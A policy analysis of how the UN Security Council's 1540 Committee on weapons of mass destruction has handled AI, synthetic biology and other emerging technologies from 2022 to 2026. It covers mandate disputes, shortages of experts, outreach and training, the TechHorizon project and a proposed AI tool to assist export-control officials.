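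Governments repeatedly argued that non-proliferation must not obstruct peaceful uses. China said so in 2022, as Iran, Brazil and South Africa had in 2016. It is reasonable to infer that this concern counts against naming technologies. If the Council named gene editing in a resolution on weapons of mass destruction, a cautious supplier might refuse to ship ordinary laboratory kits to a university in a poorer country. The Council could reduce this risk by describing the misuse, such as altering a pathogen to make it more harmful, instead of naming the tool.

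China's and Russia's statements about the mandate suggest a further objection: naming a technology might lead to a duty to regulate it. If the Committee added a row for AI to its matrix, a government that had never agreed to regulate AI would have a blank in that row. Governments may dislike how that looks, even though a blank is not a finding against them. This concern is weaker for the Committee's programme of work, which it must send to the Council each January. The Committee could name a technology there one year and drop it the next without creating any obligation for states, though a single member could still object to naming it.

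Another Security Council committee reached consensus on named technologies that autumn. The Counter-Terrorism Committee, which also consists of all fifteen Council members, met in Mumbai and New Delhi on 28 and 29 October 2022, with India in the chair, to discuss terrorists' use of new and emerging technologies. It adopted the Delhi Declaration, which deals with the internet and social media, new ways of paying and raising money, and drones. The members also said they intended to develop non-binding guiding principles to help states respond.

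The same fifteen governments, including Russia and China, agreed to name specific technologies in the Delhi Declaration a month before they renewed the 1540 mandate in general terms. They had less at stake in Delhi because the declaration is not binding, while the Council adopted resolution 2663 under Chapter VII. Terrorists were also already using social media, online payments and drones, whereas much of the concern about AI and synthetic biology was about possible future misuse. In addition, the Counter-Terrorism Committee could discuss any drone a terrorist might use, whether or not it was "specially designed" to deliver a weapon of mass destruction.

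The declaration could still have been useful to the 1540 Committee, at least on drones. But members negotiating the review report also disagreed about closer cooperation with the Counter-Terrorism Committee.

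## 2023 to December 2026: AI in Council debates and in work around the Committee

The Committee had until April 2023 to review its guidelines on the experts, but the deadline passed without an end to the no-objection procedure. In March 2026, Security Council Report wrote that the experts' proposals still needed approval under that procedure, so a single government could block work on AI or synthetic biology.

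### Briefings to the Council

At a Council briefing in March 2023, the UAE Mission to the UN welcomed the ten-year mandate and warned that the "evolving nature of proliferation" still threatened international peace and security. Resolution 2663 uses a similar phrase about the evolving risks of proliferation.

Ambassador Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, who chaired the Committee in 2025, briefed the Council in August and again on 19 November, when the chairs of two counter-terrorism committees also spoke. The text of his November remarks, the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), covers national reports, action plans, assistance, outreach and cooperation with the other two committees. It does not mention scientific advances, AI, drones, 3D printing, synthetic biology or gene editing. The Committee may have discussed these topics, but he was reporting on a year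 of its work and would probably have included any study it had finished or meeting it had held on one of these technologies.

The next annual briefing took place on 16 March 2026. According to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter on the resolution, all Council members stressed that resolution 1540 remained relevant amid geopolitical tension, "rapid technological change" and new routes to proliferation. The only requests it describes are for more help to developing countries, the prompt appointment of committee chairs, and new experts to fill the vacancies. The newsletter's summary names no particular technology and mentions no request for the Committee to study one.

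States can easily agree that technology is changing quickly, because doing so does not commit them to any action. Russia and China had accepted similar language in 2016 and 2022.

### Two programmes of work

The Committee could name a technology in its annual programme of work, but in 2025 its members could not agree on a programme. Laura Navalta, the disarmament expert at the UK's mission in New York, told UNODA that members went through six revisions without success.

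She said that late appointments had made the negotiations harder. The fifteen Council members negotiate each year over who will chair the Council's committees. Until they finish, the country holding the Council's monthly presidency chairs all the committees, so several chairs may handle the same draft programme. The Committee announced Alfaro de Alba's election only on 2 June 2025, according to the 1540 Committee's *What's New* (2025), a log of additions to its website.

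The Committee again had no chair in mid-March 2026, when the United States briefed the Council in its place. At the end of April, the Committee's experts delivered a speech in Costa Rica on behalf of Bahrain's ambassador, in his capacity as that month's Council president.

The United Kingdom nevertheless got a programme adopted for February 2026 to January 2027. The country has been a vice-chair of the Committee since 2011 and held the Council presidency in February. Navalta said the United Kingdom needed only one draft, which members adopted with minor changes. She said the draft balanced their priorities while "deliberately avoiding areas that could have led to disagreement". She did not name those areas. Technology may have been one, since members had argued in 2016 and 2022 over how to refer to it, but they had also argued over the experts and proliferation financing.

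Navalta said the programme's priorities were technical assistance, the involvement of all UN members, and scheduling events so that more governments can attend. She also said the Committee could add agenda items or hold unofficial meetings if new issues came up. A member could use either route to raise AI if no other member objected.

The Committee moved its 2026 open briefing from March to October, when disarmament specialists are already in New York for the General Assembly's First Committee. The change could help governments that want to discuss technology. At the previous open briefing, in October 2025, 42 states and nine organisations spoke.

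### What the Committee produced

The Committee continued its work in 2025 despite failing to agree on a programme. It adopted its first voluntary technical reference guide on 8 September, held the open briefing in October, and in December published a plan for the 2027 review and a multi-year outreach programme. No entry in its website log for that year mentions AI, drones, 3D printing, synthetic biology or gene editing. However, the entries are only short titles, and the log also lists notes from outreach events where experts may have discussed these subjects.

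The guide is about export controls, which paragraph 3(d) of resolution 1540 requires states to "establish, develop, review and maintain". In resolution 2663, the Council had encouraged the Committee to write guides that states "could take into consideration", so a government can ignore the guide without breaching any obligation.

Export controls were a sensible first subject for anyone concerned about new technology, because they are the main way the resolution covers DNA synthesisers, specialised printers and emailed design files. A guide could show a small licensing office how to review its control list when a new machine comes onto the market, without waiting for the Council to name the machine. But it would not help with DNA that a laboratory orders from a supplier in its own country.

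In November 2024 the Committee updated its system for matching requests for help with offers, to share requests and deliver help faster. By November 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations had offered assistance, but the Committee had received only five new requests that year. A government could use the system to ask for help with rules on gene synthesis or intangible transfers, even though neither the Council nor the Committee has told states to adopt such rules. The small number of requests suggests few governments use the system for any purpose.

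Outreach had also become less frequent. Security Council Report counted 26 events in 2025 in which the Committee participated, compared with an average of about 42 a year between 2016 and 2022. The pandemic cannot explain the 2025 figure.

### Fewer experts and blocked invitations

In March 2026 the Group of Experts had six members instead of nine, and the Committee was still considering the three vacancies. The UN Secretary-General had appointed one of the six, Luiz Carlos de Faria of Brazil, as coordinator in January. He is a nuclear engineer who worked on export controls in Brazil and later for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OPCW.

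The vacancies came at a bad time, because the experts had to begin updating the matrices for the 2027 review. If they divided the 193 countries equally, each would have about 32 to update, compared with about 21 in a full group. That leaves less time for following new technology. Navalta also mentioned UN staff cuts, which slowed translations.

The experts could not always attend meetings they were invited to. In November 2025, the United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept them away from regional and subregional meetings. Russia said at the same briefing that it opposed attempts to expand the experts' activities beyond their mandate. In its March 2026 statement to the Council, *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, Britain said that "unwarranted objections" had also affected events on "thematic" issues.

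A conference on AI or DNA synthesis would be a thematic event. Neither government said that the experts had missed such a conference, but the objections make the experts less likely to attend one if invited.

In the year to November 2025, the Committee and its experts still visited four states, at those states' invitation, to help with national action plans. On 12 March 2026, the experts and UNODA staff met Aaron Dunne, head of the trade-law office at the delivery company DHL. He described how DHL screens shipments, customers and suppliers, including against UN, US and EU sanctions lists. Such checks could help stop a listed DNA synthesiser from reaching a suspicious buyer, but they would not catch an emailed design file or a buyer who is not on any list.

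### The plan for the 2027 review

The Committee's plan for the review, published on 15 December 2025, has four themes: implementation, assistance, cooperation and outreach. These closely match the themes Mexico described for the previous review, and again none is about technology. Some members raised drones, synthetic biology and AI during that review anyway, and they could do so again under any of the four headings. But because technology has no theme of its own, it will come up only if a government or an expert raises it.

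A first draft of the report is due by 1 September 2027, about three months before the review must end. Members needed more than two months to agree on the report in both 2016 and 2022, so the timetable is realistic but leaves little room for delay. A dispute over a sentence on AI would take up time that members also need for the older disputes over the experts and financing.

Governments could influence the evidence for the review much earlier. At the October 2025 open briefing, the 1540 Committee (2025) said that it and its experts would begin updating each state's information in 2026, and asked governments to send new material. It later set a target of the end of May 2026. The United Kingdom planned to revise its entire matrix, with several ministries taking part. A government with new rules on gene synthesis or AI could include them in its submission. The matrices will therefore show more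 about countries that have such rules and choose to report them than about countries that have none.

### TechHorizon

Much of the work that does deal directly with new technology involves UNODA's 1540 Support Unit. Its staff probably have more freedom to join academic projects than the Committee's experts do, because the unit belongs to the UN Secretariat. However, they cannot set policy for the Committee or change what the resolution requires.

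One such project is 1540 TechHorizon, launched in September 2025 to look at what new technologies mean for the resolution. The University of Warwick organised a symposium for it on 29 June 2026, where UK-based researchers discussed AI, remote sensing, autonomous systems, intangible technology transfers and "X-as-a-Service" models. In these models, customers rent a capability, often online, instead of buying the equipment. They might pay a distant laboratory to make a molecule, or rent computing power to run an AI model.

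Resolution 1540 is hard to apply to rented services because its controls mostly cover items. If a customer sends instructions to a laboratory abroad and receives only test results, no listed machine or material crosses a border. The results might count as controlled technology if they are specific enough. The only services paragraph 3 mentions are those connected with exports and trans-shipment, such as transport and finance. Paragraph 2 would still require states to punish someone who knowingly helped to make a weapon, but a laboratory or cloud company may not know what its customer is making.

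Remote sensing, such as commercial satellite imagery, might help an armed group study the layout of a chemical plant, but it might also help a government notice unusual activity at one.

TechHorizon is also preparing a publication, whose contributors presented article proposals at the symposium and received comments on them. The project brings new research to the subject, but it is not a standing scientific board that the Committee could question. Its findings will affect the Committee's work only if members or experts use them.

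### Training officials and researchers

On 14 May 2026, UNODA launched an updated online course on resolution 1540, with more material on science and technology. Spain, which had pressed for attention to scientific change when it led the 2016 review, paid for the update. Participants at the launch raised the implications of AI and asked how to make the course easier for parliamentarians to use. Nearly 2,000 people have used the course since 2019, or about ten for every UN member state. That many could make a difference if they include the officials who write control lists, but users also include academics and members of the public.

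Universities matter because researchers can pass on controlled know-how in a lecture, a shared file or a visit. In May 2026, Germany's export-control office and UNODA held a conference in Tirana for academics from southeastern Europe. It was the region's first event under the Erlangen Initiative, which encourages universities to put resolution 1540 into practice. Albania's deputy defence minister, Blerina Abrazhda, said that export controls were still poorly understood in the region and that governments could not carry out the resolution alone. Participants discussed self-regulation by universities, which can begin before a government updates its laws but relies on researchers recognising risks in their own work.

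In Asia, officials discussed AI more directly. Japan and the Philippines held a forum for government and business in Manila in March 2026, with semiconductors, AI and biotechnology as a central theme. Officials there repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to judge a country's export controls. They also wanted to know how early a government spots risks and how well companies and other institutions check their own transactions. The Committee's matrix does not show either, because it records laws and other measures but not how well they work.

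Many governments in the region are at an earlier stage. Participants at another meeting in Manila that month heard that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had passed export-control laws. The other five would need a basic law before they could usefully debate which AI models or laboratory machines to put on a control list. This supports Russia's 2016 argument that states should carry out their existing duties first. However, a country writing its first law could cover intangible transfers from the start.

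### An AI tool for export control

UNODA has also proposed using AI to carry out the resolution. In November 2025, its Support Unit presented a plan for an "AI-driven export control assistance tool" at a Vancouver meeting of the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. The tool would help national authorities identify controlled items, improve their procedures and detect signs of proliferation.

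Identifying a controlled item can be difficult. An official may have only a product name and a page of specifications to compare with the technical entries on a control list. A laboratory fermenter, for instance, may be controlled only above a certain volume. An AI system could find the likely entry, point out missing details and suggest questions for the exporter. This would be most useful in countries whose licensing offices have no engineers or biologists.

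The immediate obstacle is funding, which UNODA was still seeking in June 2026, along with partners. UN officials had described the competition for donors that spring as increasingly tough. A second proposal also needed contributions. It would keep a regional coordinator in Asia and the Pacific, who would also raise awareness of risks from new science.

The tool would also need a control list to work from, and in 2016 most states had none on record for biological items. UNODA could build the tool around the lists of the Australia Group and other supplier groups, but governments outside those groups might repeat Pakistan's objection of 2004. Letting each government load its own list could avoid some of this difficulty, but the tool would then do little for governments that have none.

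If the tool missed a controlled item, an overworked official might approve a dangerous export, and if it flagged too many harmless ones, it could delay medical and scientific supplies. Licence applications contain commercial secrets, so governments would want to know where the tool stored the data and who could see it. A person could check each decision, but they would need some of the expertise the tool is meant to supply.
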